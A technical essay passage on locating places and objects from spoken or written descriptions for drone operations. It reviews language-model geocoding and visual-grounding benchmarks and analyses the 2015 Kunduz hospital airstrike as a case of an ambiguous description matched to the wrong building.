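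The aircraft's position and range are a better clue than population to which place is meant, and a drone operator's software has both. A drone with a range of 10 km can't reach the other Newports. Sorting by distance would therefore fix most cases, but only if the list is complete. At Cali, the computer listed the nearest beacon first, but the right one wasn't on the list.

### Recalling places and working out positions

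To locate "a village about midway between Winsford and Crewe", a model has to know where the two towns are and work out what lies midway. Masis and O'Connor (2025), in *Coordinates from Context*, tested these abilities separately on 1,000 descriptions from Wikipedia.

In the first test, the model received only the name and country of a place and had to give its position. In the second, it received a description without the name, along with the coordinates of the other places mentioned, and had to draw a rectangle around the place described. The table shows the average distance between the answer and the true centre.

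| Model | From the name | From the description and its neighbours' coordinates |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5, 72 billion parameters | 326 km | 36 km |
| Llama 3.3, 70 billion | 215 km | 83 km |
| Llama 3.1, 405 billion | 217 km | 92 km |

All three models were much weaker at recalling positions than at reasoning from positions they had been given. The gap somewhat exaggerates the difference, because the middle of the neighbours' coordinates is often close to the right answer. The models also drew rectangles poorly. Only 19% of the area the best model drew lay inside the true rectangle, and its rectangle covered 37% of the true area.

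Masis and O'Connor found that many rectangles were too big because the models often used the largest and smallest coordinates among the neighbouring places as the edges. If a description mentions one town to the north of the village and another to the south, the rectangle stretches from one town to the other.

Another common error was a missing minus sign, as in 95.163 instead of -95.163. Longitudes west of Greenwich are negative, so this moves a place in Texas to Asia. Both are valid longitudes, so a range check would miss the error.

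The results suggest using a gazetteer to supply the positions and the model to interpret the words around them. A specially trained Qwen model had an average error of 241 km when Google Maps supplied the positions of neighbouring places, and 628 km when another language model supplied them. Even an error of 241 km is far too large for steering an aircraft. Part of it came from the lookup, since with perfect coordinates for the neighbouring places, the same model's average error was 136 km.

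### When a lookup makes the answer worse

Giving a language model a geocoder doesn't always help it locate a place. Mioduski (2025), in *Benchmarking Large Language Models for Geolocating Colonial Virginia Land Grants*, tested models on 43 grants from the early eighteenth century. A typical grant describes the land by swamps, creeks and neighbours, such as 400 acres on the south side of a swamp "by run of Holloway Sw". Some models answered directly, while others could query Google's geocoder up to twelve times and average several positions.

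| Model | Average error alone | Average error with lookups | Median error alone | Median error with lookups |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | 28.5 km | 37.2 km | 25.4 km | 34.2 km |
| o4-mini | 41.6 km | 37.6 km | 27.4 km | 33.6 km |

Lookups made GPT-4.1 about 30% worse. For o4-mini, they reduced the average error but raised the median, which suggests that they prevented some very bad answers while making typical ones worse.

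Mioduski attributes the loss of accuracy to the first geocoder lookup. If the geocoder returned a modern place with a similar name, the model tended to keep that location and average it with later results, so the final point was wrong even when some of those results were right. In another grant, the geocoder found the right place, and the error fell from 9 km to 1.5 km.

The same study includes an older program that extracts names and ranks GeoNames matches by population. It read "St. Paul's Parish", a colonial church district in central Virginia, as "St. Paul" and chose the modern town of Saint Paul, about 400 km away. Ranking by population was not the only cause of the error, since a modern gazetteer may well have no entry for the parish.

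This test is small, with 43 cases, and its old place names make it hard for a modern geocoder. The results don't contradict Masis and O'Connor, because most of the neighbouring places in their test were in the database. The results do mean a program should check whether a lookup result fits the rest of the description before using it. If the operator mentions a river and the geocoder returns a town with no river within 30 km, the program should discard the town or report the conflict.

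### Distances and directions in collectors' notes

Museum records are probably the large collection of place descriptions most similar to those a drone operator gives. For a century, collectors wrote notes such as "C. 10 km N of Lake Wanaka, 1 km N of Makarora". *Georeferencing complex relative locality descriptions with large language models* (Fernando, Ranathunga and colleagues, 2025) trained a small model, Mistral 7B, on notes whose true positions were known, then tested it on other notes from the same region.

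In New Zealand, 70% of the model's answers were within 10 km of the true position, 25% within 1 km and 8% within 100 m. It did much better in New York State, where 67% were within 1 km. The researchers attribute this to New York having more records per square kilometre, which gave the model more chances to learn local names. The model learned specific places much more than a general skill. When trained only on Australian records, it missed New Zealand sites by an average of 1,314 km.

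In the New Zealand test, the model placed 32% of notes longer than 120 characters within 1 km, but only 4% of those under 30 characters. The longer notes contained more place names, distances and directions. An operator who adds a second landmark will probably help the software find the place, even if the addition seems repetitive.

General-purpose models did worse than the trained one. On 500 of the New Zealand notes, GPT-5 put 5% to 10% of its answers within 1 km, depending on the wording of the prompt, compared with 31% for the trained model. When the distances were deleted from 59 notes, so that "30 miles S of Auckland City" became "S of Auckland City", the trained model did slightly worse, as expected, but GPT-4o did better. The sample is small and GPT-4o is now an old model, but the result is a reason not to assume that a model uses every number in a command.

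Fernando and colleagues (2026) reverse the problem, using the collectors' positions to work out where the named place must be. If a collector stood at a known point "1 km east of Kauangaroa", Kauangaroa is 1 km west of that point. In the researchers' example, this calculation alone gives a point about 310 m from the true position. Their own methods, which also used two vaguer notes about the same place, were off by 0.7 to 0.8 km, but it would be hard to know in advance which note to trust.

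To combine the notes, one of their methods gives each candidate position a score and picks the highest. For a note with a direction and a distance, the score is

−(direction error)² / (2 × 47²) − (distance error)² / (2 × 4²),

with direction in degrees and distance in kilometres. Being 47 degrees off in direction therefore costs as much as being 4 km off in distance. The researchers took these numbers from other notes in the collection. Half of the stated directions were off by more than 47 degrees, which is more than the difference between north and north-east. "Near" and similar words could mean anything up to 14 km in 90% of cases.

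Some of this vagueness must come from wrong records and from measuring to the centre of large places. An operator with a compass should also give more accurate directions than a botanist remembering a walk. But software that treats "north of" as exactly zero degrees gives the phrase far more precision than these collectors did.

The scoring method was weakest when the notes gave only directions, with no distance. On these notes, its average error was 34.6 km, compared with 6.5 km for GPT-5.1. "The compound north of the road" also gives a direction without a distance.

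### The 161 km yardstick

Many geocoding studies count an answer as correct if it is within 161 km, or 100 miles, of the true position. Horde-Vo and colleagues trace the measure to a 2010 paper on locating Twitter users. It suits that purpose and is reasonable for mapping disease outbreaks by region, but a circle of that radius covers about 81,000 square kilometres, nearly the area of Austria.

The 2026 test on New Zealand place names shows that a high score on this measure reveals little. The scoring method and GPT-5.1 both reached 99.5%, missing the same two of 365 places, probably because of errors in the original records. At 1 km, neither scored above 36%. A dash in the table marks a distance that the researchers' main results leave out.

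| Task | Method | Within 161 km | Within 10 km | Within 1 km | Within 100 m |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 365 New Zealand place names | Scoring formula | 99.5% | – | 36.0% | – |
| The same names | GPT-5.1, two prompts | 99.5% | – | 28.1% and 30.9% | – |
| New Zealand collectors' notes | Trained Mistral 7B | – | 70.4% | 25.4% | 7.7% |
| New York collectors' notes | Trained Mistral 7B | – | 84.9% | 66.7% | – |
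| 500 New Zealand notes | GPT-5, best prompt | – | 59.4% | 10.0% | – |

These models all date from 2025 or earlier, and newer ones may well do better. Some of the true positions are also uncertain, particularly for notes that predate satellite navigation. This uncertainty limits how high any model can score at 100 m.

Even 1 km is a loose accuracy standard for a drone. A circle with a radius of 1 km covers 3.14 square kilometres, so a camera that sees a square 170 m on a side would need about 109 pictures to search it, without any overlap. With a radius of 10 km, it would need nearly 11,000. A test for drone commands should therefore report the share of answers within 100 m of the true location or, better, the share for which the object would have been in the first picture.

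### 500 metres east of which part?

A model that recalls coordinates and does arithmetic perfectly can still make a large error, because a gazetteer usually stores a place as a single point. For example, the Fury command refers to a location "500m East of the airfield". If the runway is 3 km long and runs east to west, with the gazetteer's point at its centre, then 500 m east of that point is still on the runway.

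The runway's eastern end is 1,500 m from its centre, so a point 500 m east of the centre is still on the runway, while a point 500 m east of the end is in the fields beyond, 2,000 m from the centre. The two points are 1.5 km apart, so a camera view 170 m wide could not include both.

Most people would mean the second point, because they would describe a truck at the first as "on the runway". A program with the airfield's outline can reject any answer that falls inside it. With only the centre point, the program cannot detect that its answer is on the runway. Averaging the two points, as the models in the Virginia study did with their lookups, would be worse still, because the average, 1,250 m east of the centre, is also on the runway and matches neither reading.

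Errors in direction also shift the estimated point. If "east" is off by 47 degrees, a point 500 m away shifts by 2 × 500 × sin 23.5°, or about 400 m.

### What the tool should return

A geocoder that kept its margin of error and its other candidates would return something like the following for the truck, with invented details.

| Rank | Position | Error radius | Source and method |
|---|---|---|---|
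| 1 | 500 m east of the runway's eastern end | 400 m | Airfield outline from a map, distance from the command |
| 2 | 500 m east of the airfield's centre, on the runway | 400 m | Gazetteer point, distance from the command |
| 3 | 500 m east of another airfield, 38 km away | 400 m | Second match for "airfield" |

The tool needs to return both the radius and the list, because they cover different errors, as at Belgrade and Cali.

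Museum staff have long used the point-radius method to turn place descriptions into coordinates. It records a position and a circle of uncertainty, but takes 5 to 15 minutes per description by hand. GEOLocate, a program for museum records, returns several ranked positions for a person to check. *Large Language Models for Geolocation Extraction in Humanitarian Crisis Response* (Cafferata, Demarco et al., 2025) describes an agent that searches GeoNames for the places in aid reports, records the identifier of each entry it selects and gives a reason for finishing. A reviewer can look up the identifier to quickly check whether the agent chose the wrong town. The written reason is weaker evidence, because a model can produce a plausible one for a wrong choice.

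Language models don't supply the error radius by themselves, which Fernando and colleagues name as a drawback of their trained model. As with drone plans, one option is to ask the model several times and compare the answers. In the Virginia study, combining five answers from OpenAI's o3 model by looking for at least three within 500 m of each other reduced the average error from 23.4 km to 19.2 km. But answers that agree can still all be wrong. A safer radius comes from past errors on similar descriptions, as with the 47 degrees and 4 km above, if someone has collected them for the same kind of operator and terrain.

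An operator can't study a table for every command, but the software can decide when to show one based on how much ground the camera covers. If two candidate locations are 40 m apart, both will appear in the same picture, so either will do. If they are too far apart to fit in one picture, the operator should choose between them on a map before the drone leaves.

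## A verbal description matched to the wrong building: Kunduz 2015

On 3 October 2015, the crew of an American AC-130 gunship, an armed aircraft that circles its target, fired on a hospital run by Médecins Sans Frontières (MSF, or Doctors Without Borders) in Kunduz, a city in northern Afghanistan. They mistook it for a compound about 400 metres away. At Belgrade and Cali, people used coordinates for the wrong place, but the Kunduz crew received the right coordinates and ended up following a spoken description instead.

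The Taliban had captured Kunduz a few days earlier, and a small US special forces team was helping Afghan units retake it. The intended target was the local office of the National Directorate of Security (NDS), the Afghan intelligence agency. The Americans and Afghans thought the office was now a Taliban command post. Most of what follows comes from U.S. Central Command's *Summary of the Airstrike on the MSF Trauma Center in Kunduz, Afghanistan* and the U.S. Department of Defense's *Lessons Learned Vignette*, a set of slides for teaching the case.

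### The coordinates and the open field

The Afghan unit gave the coordinates of the NDS compound to the American commander on the ground. He passed them to the aircraft through a joint terminal attack controller, the member of a ground team who directs aircraft by radio. The official summary, quoted by Texas Public Radio (2016), calls these coordinates correct.

The crew had taken off an hour early with little more than a radio frequency, a call sign and approximate coordinates. As usual, they expected to receive the rest by satellite link on the way, but the link failed after takeoff. Over Kunduz, they concluded that someone had fired a missile at them and moved their orbit several miles out. According to the U.S. Department of Defense, the sensors could not track the coordinates accurately from that angle and distance, and pointed at an open field instead.

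A small error in camera angle can centre the picture on the wrong spot even when the target's position is correct, and the miss grows with distance. The Intercept's *Death from the Sky* gives the aircraft's altitude as about 7,000 feet, or 2.1 km. From that height, a camera pointed half a degree too high at a target 2.5 km away along the ground would centre the picture about 45 m beyond it. At 10 km, where the line of sight is much shallower, the same error would move the picture about 450 m.

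The exact error is unknown, but the reported distances put the field between 100 and 700 m from the NDS compound, the place the coordinates described. Sisk (2016) writes in *Aircrew Had Doubts in Kunduz Airstrike; Ground Team Said 'Engage'* that the crew noticed a large complex 300 m south-west of the field. This was the hospital, which was about 400 m from the compound.

The crew were right to think something had gone wrong, since nobody would have sent them to an empty field. Someone might have passed on the wrong coordinates or typed them in wrongly, which would have made them worthless. Or the sensors might have been pointing at the wrong place, in which case the coordinates were still the best information on board. A map that did not depend on the sensors would have helped, because it would have shown that the coordinates fell on the NDS compound. The crew instead asked the ground team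 to describe the building.

### A description at second hand

The controller could not see the building either. The American team was at the provincial governor's compound, about 400 m from the target, with no line of sight to it. The Afghan unit that was going to attack the NDS compound described it, and the controller interpreted the description and relayed it by radio.

The U.S. Department of Defense writes that the description "lacked distinction" and could have fit numerous structures in Kunduz. The hospital was one of them. The Intercept quotes General John Campbell, then the American commander in Afghanistan, as saying that the crew found the "closest, largest building" that matched.

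"Closest" here means closest to the field. The sensor error had shifted where the crew began searching, and the description fitted too many buildings to correct the error. If the sensors had settled on a field on the other side of the NDS compound, the same description might well have led the crew to the right building, or to a third one.

Texas Public Radio reports that the television sensor operator warned that the target might be wrong and suggested another structure. According to U.S. Central Command, the crew then turned the weapons back to the first building, the hospital, after an exchange involving the ground commander and the controller. At that point, the people on the ground could not see either of the two buildings the crew had in view.

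### Why asking did not help

The crew circled for more than an hour and asked for confirmation several times. Sisk's article gives three of these exchanges.

| What the crew wanted to know | Reply from the ground | What was wrong with the reply |
|---|---|---|
| Is the large complex near the field the target? | Yes, it is the correct compound | The controller could not see the complex |
| Is it still the target, given nine people walking about without weapons? | The Taliban control the compound, and the people are hostile | It described what the ground team believed about the NDS compound |
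| Is the T-shaped building the one to strike? | "You are clear to engage" | It gave permission without answering the question |

The U.S. Department of Defense describes other requests for verification that brought only "affirmative" or "affirm".

The crew did not know that the controller could not see the target, so they took "affirmative" as confirmation from someone looking at the building from the ground. The controller had passed on the right coordinates and presumably assumed that the crew were looking at the place they marked, so the questions would have sounded like a careful crew checking its permission. Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Leadership Failures at Many Levels* quotes General Joseph Votel, the head of Central Command, as saying that neither side was fully aware of what the other was seeing or doing.

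The controller would have said "affirmative" whichever building the crew had on their screen, so they learned no more from the reply than the reviewers at Belgrade had learned from the circular database check. The replies may also have done harm, since each "affirm" probably made the crew's doubts seem less reasonable.

The questions also contained their own answers. Someone who had never seen the building could answer "Confirm it is the T-shaped building" with one word. To answer "What shape is the main building?", the controller would have had to ask the Afghan unit, and a reply such as "a square, with a courtyard" would have stopped the attack. The first confirmation took fifteen seconds, hardly enough time to pass a question to another unit in another language and get a reply, so the controller was probably answering from what the team already believed.

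The distance to the field could have exposed the error even without the Afghan unit. The coordinates marked the target itself, so a crew report of "a complex 300 metres south-west of your coordinates" would have described a different building. Sisk's account leaves it unclear whether the crew gave this distance over the radio. If they did, the controller confirmed the building even though the distance ruled it out.

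Lighting might also have distinguished the two places. The Intercept describes the hospital as one of the few buildings in Kunduz with a generator and the only one lit up that night. People expecting an attack on their command post would probably have kept it dark.

Without its satellite link, the aircraft could not send video, and the controller's video receiver was not working either, so the crew and the controller could not look at the same picture. Even with clear video, the controller, who had never seen the NDS compound from this side, would have had to show the screen to an Afghan soldier who had. Reading the description back would not have helped much either, because a read-back catches misheard words and this description fit both buildings.

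### A correct list that nobody on board could read

U.S. Central Command confirms that MSF gave the hospital's correct coordinates to several American officials, and that the military entered them properly in its no-strike list, a database of places that its forces must not attack. Unlike the list at Belgrade, which had the embassy at its old address, this one was correct, but the crew had no ready access to it during the flight. The U.S. Department of Defense adds that the ground team did not know of any MSF hospital in the city.

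The hospital also had no red cross or similar symbol that the crew could easily see at night.

U.S. Central Command's *CENTCOM releases investigation into airstrike on Doctors Without Borders trauma center* (2016) reports that aircraft now carry the no-strike list from the start, so crews still have it if a link fails. This is a good change and probably the cheapest available, but it depends on knowing the position of the building on the screen. If the sensors are off by several hundred metres, the crew could look up the wrong position and find nothing. The lookup would be most reliable if it returned every protected site within the possible error, which in this case would have included a hospital within 700 m.

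The gunship began firing at about 2:08 a.m. MSF staff began alerting American officials at about 2:19, but those officials did not know which aircraft was involved, and the message passed through several levels of command before the ground commander understood what was happening. Until then, his team assumed the gunship was hitting the NDS compound and was waiting for a damage report. He halted the attack at about 2:38. MSF has questioned the official account of how long the attack lasted, and its country director wrote in his log at 2:53 that the plane had just bombed again.

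The investigation counted at least 30 dead and 37 injured. Doctors Without Borders (MSF) later put the toll at 42 dead, 14 of them its own staff. US Central Command acknowledges the higher figure and says the US government relied mainly on MSF for its estimates and did not verify them independently.

### Whether somebody meant the hospital

The investigators concluded that human errors and equipment failures together caused the attack, and that none of the Americans involved knew the building was a hospital. They interviewed more than 65 witnesses, including American and Afghan soldiers, and compiled over 3,000 pages of documents. Campbell's command disciplined twelve of the sixteen servicemembers whose conduct the investigators had questioned, and other commanders dealt with the rest.

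Matthieu Aikins, who investigated the attack for the *New York Times Magazine*, suspects that Afghan forces contributed to the error. In an interview for PBS's *Did Afghan troops manipulate the U.S. into bombing Doctors Without Borders hospital*, he cited evidence from his own reporting and from documents in the military's redacted report that Afghan forces may have given an exact description of the hospital as the target. He also told The World's *Probe reveals new details about US attack* (2016) that there had long been tension between Afghan forces and MSF.

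There is plenty of evidence of a motive for attacking the hospital. More than 20 Afghan officials and members of the security forces told The Intercept that the Taliban had attacked from inside it, and one commander accused MSF of "patching up fighters and sending them back out". Afghan officials defended the attack immediately afterwards, saying the Taliban were using the building. MSF denies that there were any armed fighters in it, and a man who worked across the street said he had never seen any enter. The Intercept also cites an Associated Press report that a senior American special forces officer wrote, the day before the attack, that the Taliban controlled the hospital and that he planned to clear it. This is hard to reconcile with the claim that the ground team had not heard of the hospital, unless what he wrote never reached them.

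But a motive shows only that some Afghan soldiers might have welcomed the attack. Guilhem Molinie, who led MSF in Afghanistan, found it hard to accept that the attack was entirely a mistake. He also thought, though, that some Afghans "work backwards" to a justification because they cannot believe the Americans blundered. People who reason this way would defend the attack whether or not anyone had planned it.

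The strongest evidence against a plan to have the Americans hit the hospital is that the Afghan forces gave them the coordinates of the NDS compound, when they could have given the hospital's. They also could not have known that the aircraft's sensors would fail and that its crew would ask for a description. An Afghan soldier could still have deliberately described the hospital when the crew asked. The official finding does not rule this out, because it concerns what the Americans knew, and they could have been honestly mistaken even if the soldier misled them on purpose.

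Whether the match suggests intent depends on how specific the description was. If the Afghan unit said only that the target was a large building in a walled compound, the hospital's match is unsurprising and hardly evidence of intent. If the unit volunteered a T-shaped main building and a particular arch, and the NDS compound had neither, the suspicion becomes serious. The official slides say the controller passed on an intent to strike a T-shaped building, and Sisk reports that the crew asked about one. It matters who mentioned the shape first, because the controller may only have been repeating what the crew could see. When the report came out, Doctors Without Borders put the wording of the description first on its list of questions.

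An honest error seems more likely, since the coordinates were correct and two separate failures led to the request for a description. The evidence for manipulation is a few documents and interviews with people who had reasons to be angry. But the case against it rests on the American military's inquiry into itself, and the US government refused an independent one. In either case, the crew had one sign that something was wrong, because the coordinates and the description led to different places.

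### What a description must exclude

Suppose there are 20 large compounds in the part of the city that the crew can search, and one is the target. The description is true of the target, and it also fits each of the other 19 with probability *p*. If the crew pick at random among the compounds that fit, the chance that they pick the target is

(1 − (1 − *p*)²⁰) / (20 × *p*).

If the description fits a quarter of the other compounds, this chance is about 20%, even though every word of the description is true. If the ground team then adds another true detail, the chance rises only to 22% when nine out of ten of the remaining compounds share that detail, but to 79% when one in ten does. The rarer detail is no more accurate than the common one, but it is far more useful because it rules out nearly all the other buildings.

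The hospital fit the description, so comparing the building on the screen with that description was not enough to confirm the target. The crew also needed to know how many other buildings fit, and the only way to find out was to look at them. Software that matches a description to a drone's images and returns the best match also needs to check how many other buildings fit.

Coordinates rule out almost every wrong building, so dropping them was a serious loss. Even with the sensors off by up to 700 m, the crew could have listed the large compounds within that distance of the field and looked for something that set each apart, such as a lit window, the number of gates or the side on which the road ran. The person describing the target is thinking about one building and can't choose these details well. The crew could see the others, so they were the ones who could ask about a detail that only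 the right building would have.

Every compound on the invented map has a wall, so "the walled compound north of the road" still fits both A and B, even though it sounds more careful than the original command. "The compound between the two roads" fits only A.

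## Finding the described object in drone images: the UniRef-UAV benchmark

The crew at Kunduz had to match a spoken description to a building on their screens. Software can attempt the same task, called visual grounding, by taking a picture and a phrase and returning the position of the object the phrase describes. The PEACE drone agent relied on a detector that could recognize only five kinds of object in simulation, whereas a grounding model accepts any phrase, such as "the white car nearest the gate".

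### From a phrase to a box

The answer is usually a bounding box, a rectangle drawn tightly around the object. General vision-language models write the box as text. In *UniRef-UAV*, Tian, Xie and colleagues (2026) asked such models to locate what a phrase describes and reply with either the box's corners, on a scale from 0 to 1,000 across the picture, or an empty list. In a picture 1,920 pixels wide, each step on that scale covers about two pixels.

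Specialised models compare candidates instead. Wang, Di and colleagues (2026), in *GrabVG*, describe one that works in five steps:

1. One network turns the picture into lists of numbers, and another does the same for the phrase.
2. The program proposes many boxes that might contain an object.
3. It scores each box against the phrase and keeps the best ones.
4. It samples more detail in and around each remaining box and compares the box's position with its neighbours', which helps with a phrase like "the car behind the bus".
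5. It scores the boxes again and returns the one with the highest score.

The program returns the highest-scoring box, however low its score. Suppose an operator asks for "the walled compound", and two compounds in the picture score 0.81 and 0.78. The program returns only the first, so the operator doesn't learn that the second scored almost as high. If the picture shows only fields and a barn, the program might return the barn with a score of 0.12.

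A program can instead return every box that scores above a threshold. With a threshold of 0.6, it would return both compounds in the first picture and nothing in the second. UAV-URNet, the model Tian and colleagues built for their benchmark, works this way and uses the same threshold.

### Scoring a box

Researchers score a model by comparing its box with a reference box that people have drawn or checked. The usual measure is intersection over union, the area the two boxes share divided by the total area they cover.

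Suppose the correct box around a car is 40 pixels wide and 20 high, or 800 pixels. The model's box is the same size but 10 pixels too far to the right, so the two boxes share 30 × 20 = 600 pixels and together cover 800 + 800 − 600 = 1,000. The score is 600 / 1,000 = 0.6, which passes the usual threshold of 0.5. If the model's box is 15 pixels too far to the right, the score is 500 / 1,100 = 0.45, and the answer counts as wrong.

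That may be too strict for a drone. A camera with a 60-degree field of view, pointed straight down from 150 m, captures a strip about 173 m wide. If the image is 1,920 pixels wide, each pixel covers 9 cm, so the failed box is only 1.4 m off. A drone that centred its camera there would still show the right car. Under this score, a slightly misplaced box and a box around a different car are the same error, although only the second would mislead the operator.

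### No object, one object or several

UniRef-UAV has 156,987 queries on 48,470 drone images from 22 public datasets. Of these queries, 110,869 (71%) match one object, 34,616 (22%) match several, and 11,502 (7%) match none. For the queries with no match, annotators picked objects that could plausibly appear in the scene but did not. About two thirds of the queries are text only, and the rest add a reference image of the object.

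An answer is correct only if the model returns exactly the right set of boxes, so finding two of three matching cars counts as wrong. A model that always returns one box therefore fails every query that matches several objects or none, and can get at most 71% of the queries right.

The table gives scores for text-only queries. The first five models had no training on the benchmark, and the last two did.

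| Model | Exactly the right boxes | No box when the object was absent |
|---|---|---|
| TransVG (always one box) | 3.4% | 0.0% |
| CLIP-VG (always one box) | 5.2% | 0.0% |
| MM-Grounding DINO | 12.7% | 96.4% |
| Qwen3.6, 27 billion parameters | 20.5% | 3.0% |
| Gemma 4, 31 billion | 20.4% | 84.0% |
| Qwen3.5, 0.8 billion, trained | 32.0% | 49.2% |
| UAV-URNet, trained | 52.8% | 96.4% |

Qwen3.6 and Gemma 4 found the right boxes equally often, but Qwen3.6 almost never returned an empty list, even though its prompt allowed one. If an operator asked for a truck that wasn't there, Qwen3.6 would usually return a box and Gemma 4 would usually return nothing. A test that only asked for objects present in the images would have rated the two models the same.

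A model that rarely returns usable boxes can also score well on absent objects. The researchers counted any reply that their program could not read as an empty list, so a badly formatted answer scored as a correct refusal when the query's object was absent. Ferret-v2 got every absent-object query right when it received both text and a reference picture, but it returned the right boxes for only 6% of queries.

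Reference pictures helped a great deal. Qwen3.6's scores rose to 58.5% and 82.8% with one, although on a different set of queries. UAV-URNet returned the right boxes for 65.3% of queries when the picture came from the same source as the scene, typically a crop of the same object from a frame two or three seconds away, and for 47.2% when it showed a similar object from the web. This supports letting operators tap an object on live video as they speak. Tapping is less useful for "the compound north of the road" if no drone has yet seen the compound.

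### Ambiguous phrases

The queries with several correct objects don't test referential ambiguity, because annotators wrote each description to fit exactly the objects they had selected. For example, "the white vans" is correct if they selected every white van in the picture. *RefDrone* (Sun, Liu and colleagues, 2025), an earlier drone benchmark, used a language model to check whether each description also fitted other objects, and sent it back for rewriting if it did. This check would have rejected "the compound north of the road" for a picture with two such compounds.

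Scores on these benchmarks therefore come from clearer descriptions than operators are likely to give. Still, a model that can return several boxes is useful when a description is unclear. If the operator says "the compound" and the model returns two boxes, that is a simple sign that the software should not choose by itself. A model that returns only one box does not provide that sign.

### Small objects and look-alikes

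In *RefAerial*, Hu, Song and colleagues (2026) tested how much harder aerial pictures are than ordinary photographs. They collected 10,056 drone pictures taken at 30, 90 and 150 m. Each picture has an average of 11.4 described objects, compared with two or three in the usual sets of ground photographs, and many of the objects have near-identical neighbours.

Four models that scored between 80% and 91% on RefCOCO, a standard set of ground photographs, fell to between 14% and 27% on the aerial pictures, even after training on them. SegVG, for example, fell from 86.8% to 26.5%. The researchers' own model reached 28.2%. At an overlap threshold of 0.8 instead of 0.5, no model scored above 6.4%.

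Part of the drop may come from the scoring, because the same error in pixels lowers the score more on a small object. A box shifted 4 pixels to one side scores 0.92 on an object 100 pixels square but 0.43 on one 10 pixels square. Hu and colleagues don't report how many of the failed boxes were on the right object.

The models in this test also date from 2021 to 2024. GrabVG reached 67% and 80% on two other drone datasets, but their pictures and phrases differ, so these figures don't show how it would do on RefAerial. An overall figure for finding objects from the air would mean little without the height, the size of the object and the number of look-alikes.

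### Descriptions that only imply the object

People often describe an object by its part in events instead of its appearance. *DVGBench* (Zhou, Chen and colleagues, 2026) has two descriptions for each of 2,863 objects in drone pictures. One uses visible features such as colour and position, while the other requires some knowledge of the situation, as in "people trapped by floodwater".

On the implied descriptions, Qwen2.5-VL with 7 billion parameters found 43.8% of the objects, InternVL3.5 with 8 billion found 28.8%, and DeepSeek-VL2-Tiny found 19.6%. The researchers trained a version of Qwen2.5-VL, DroneVG-R1, to rewrite the implied description as a description of what is visible before drawing the box. It found 52.1% of the objects.

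One query is "the vehicle that was rear-ended", for a picture of two racing cars. Sparks fly from the silver car, which lost control and ran into the car in front. InternVL3.5 and Qwen2.5-VL interpreted the sparks as a sign that the silver car had been hit, and selected it. DroneVG-R1 output "orange hood" and selected the car in front. An operator could check those two words against the picture much more easily than a paragraph of reasoning about the crash. The words could also serve as a read-back.

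Zhou and colleagues also counted how often a model found the same object from both the implied description and the one naming visible features. Qwen2.5-VL found 43.8% of objects from the implied description, but only 34.4% from both. It therefore missed about a fifth of the objects it had found from the implied description when the wording named visible features instead. An operator who rephrases a command to make it clearer may get a different bounding box.

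### Deliberately false descriptions

*Towards Open-World Referring Expression Comprehension* (Wu and Zhang, 2026) presents OpenRef, a benchmark that includes descriptions with a deliberate error. A language model changed a colour, position, noun or name so that the description no longer fitted anything in the picture, and people checked the result. The pictures are a mixture of drone views, ground photographs and synthetic images, so the scores don't reflect performance on drone images alone.

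OpenRef also gives separate scores for descriptions of one object and of several. These are more lenient than UniRef-UAV's, because a model that finds two of three cars gets 0.8 instead of nothing. For false descriptions, the score is 1 if the model returns no box. Otherwise it is the product of (1 − confidence) over all the boxes returned, so one box with a confidence of 0.9 scores 0.1, and two with a confidence of 0.5 each score 0.25. The table shows these scores out of 100.

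| Model | One object | Several objects | False description |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grounding DINO | 58.3 | 25.2 | 47.1 |
| Qwen2-VL, 7 billion | 16.7 | 16.8 | 90.9 |
| Qwen2.5-VL, 7 billion | 61.8 | 28.1 | 14.1 |
| GLM-4.6V, 9 billion | 72.9 | 21.1 | 78.7 |
| Qwen3-VL, 8 billion | 74.7 | 35.5 | 84.6 |

Every model except Qwen2-VL did far worse with several objects than with one. Qwen2.5-VL was good at finding a single object, but it also nearly always drew a box when the description was false.

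Operators will sometimes misdescribe an object. Someone who asks for "the red truck" may have misremembered a blue one, or may mean a red truck that has driven away. If the model returns the blue truck without comment, the operator can't tell which has happened. A reply such as "no red truck here, but one blue truck" would leave the decision to the operator, who knows what they saw.

Wu and Zhang found a simple way to catch some of these errors. They separately ask the model how many objects fit the description, and have it look again if the count differs from the number of boxes. This raised GLM-4.6V's score on descriptions of several objects from 21.1 to 60.0. A Qwen3-VL model with 2 billion parameters returned no box for 90.8% of the false descriptions, up from 32.8%. But GLM-4.6V got slightly worse at rejecting false descriptions, falling from 70.6% to 66.8%, so developers would need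 to test the method on their own model.

### From the box to a ground position

A drone can keep its camera on a box without knowing where the object is on a map. Another drone, a satellite or a written record needs coordinates. Suppose a drone hovers 90 m above flat ground with its camera facing 30 degrees east of north and pointing 45 degrees below the horizon. The picture is 1,920 pixels wide and covers 60 degrees. The software works out the position like this:

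1. It takes the centre of the box, which is 200 pixels directly above the middle of the picture.
2. It converts the pixels to an angle. For this camera, the angle is arctan(200 / 1,663), or 6.86 degrees, where 1,663 is half the picture's width divided by the tangent of 30 degrees.
3. It subtracts this from the camera's angle, so the line to the object points 38.14 degrees below the horizon.
4. It calculates where that line meets the ground: 90 / tan 38.14° = 114.6 m from the point below the drone.
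5. It splits this distance by direction into 57.3 m east and 99.2 m north, and adds both to the drone's own position.

An error in the camera's angle shifts the calculated ground position. At a distance of 1,000 m, a one-degree error moves the line of sight by 1,000 × tan 1°, or about 17 m. The error on the ground is the same if the camera points straight down, but much larger if the line of sight meets the ground at a shallow angle.

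| Camera angle below the horizon | Height for a distance of 1,000 m | Error if the recorded angle is one degree too shallow |
|---|---|---|
| 90° (straight down) | 1,000 m | 17 m |
| 60° | 866 m | 20 m |
| 30° | 500 m | 36 m |
| 10° | 174 m | 112 m |

Other errors add to this. At 30 degrees, an object on ground 20 m higher than the software assumes appears 35 m too far away. A heading error of one degree moves the point 15 m sideways, and the drone's position might be 5 m off. If these errors are independent, they combine to √(36² + 35² + 15² + 5²), or about 53 m. The box that failed the overlap test because it was 15 pixels to one side would add only about 9 m at this distance.

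A second drone with a camera view 170 m wide would probably still have the object in its first picture, but might not identify which one to watch. In a car park with bays 2.5 m wide, even 17 m spans about seven cars. If the first drone sends the coordinates and its picture with the box drawn on it, the second drone or its operator can use the picture to pick out the right car.

### What lies outside the picture

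A benchmark supplies the picture, but on a real mission an earlier step decides where the drone should look. If that step sends the drone to compound A on the invented map when the operator meant B, 940 m away, a benchmark would still score a perfect box around A as correct. A model that returns every match would also miss B, because B isn't in the picture.

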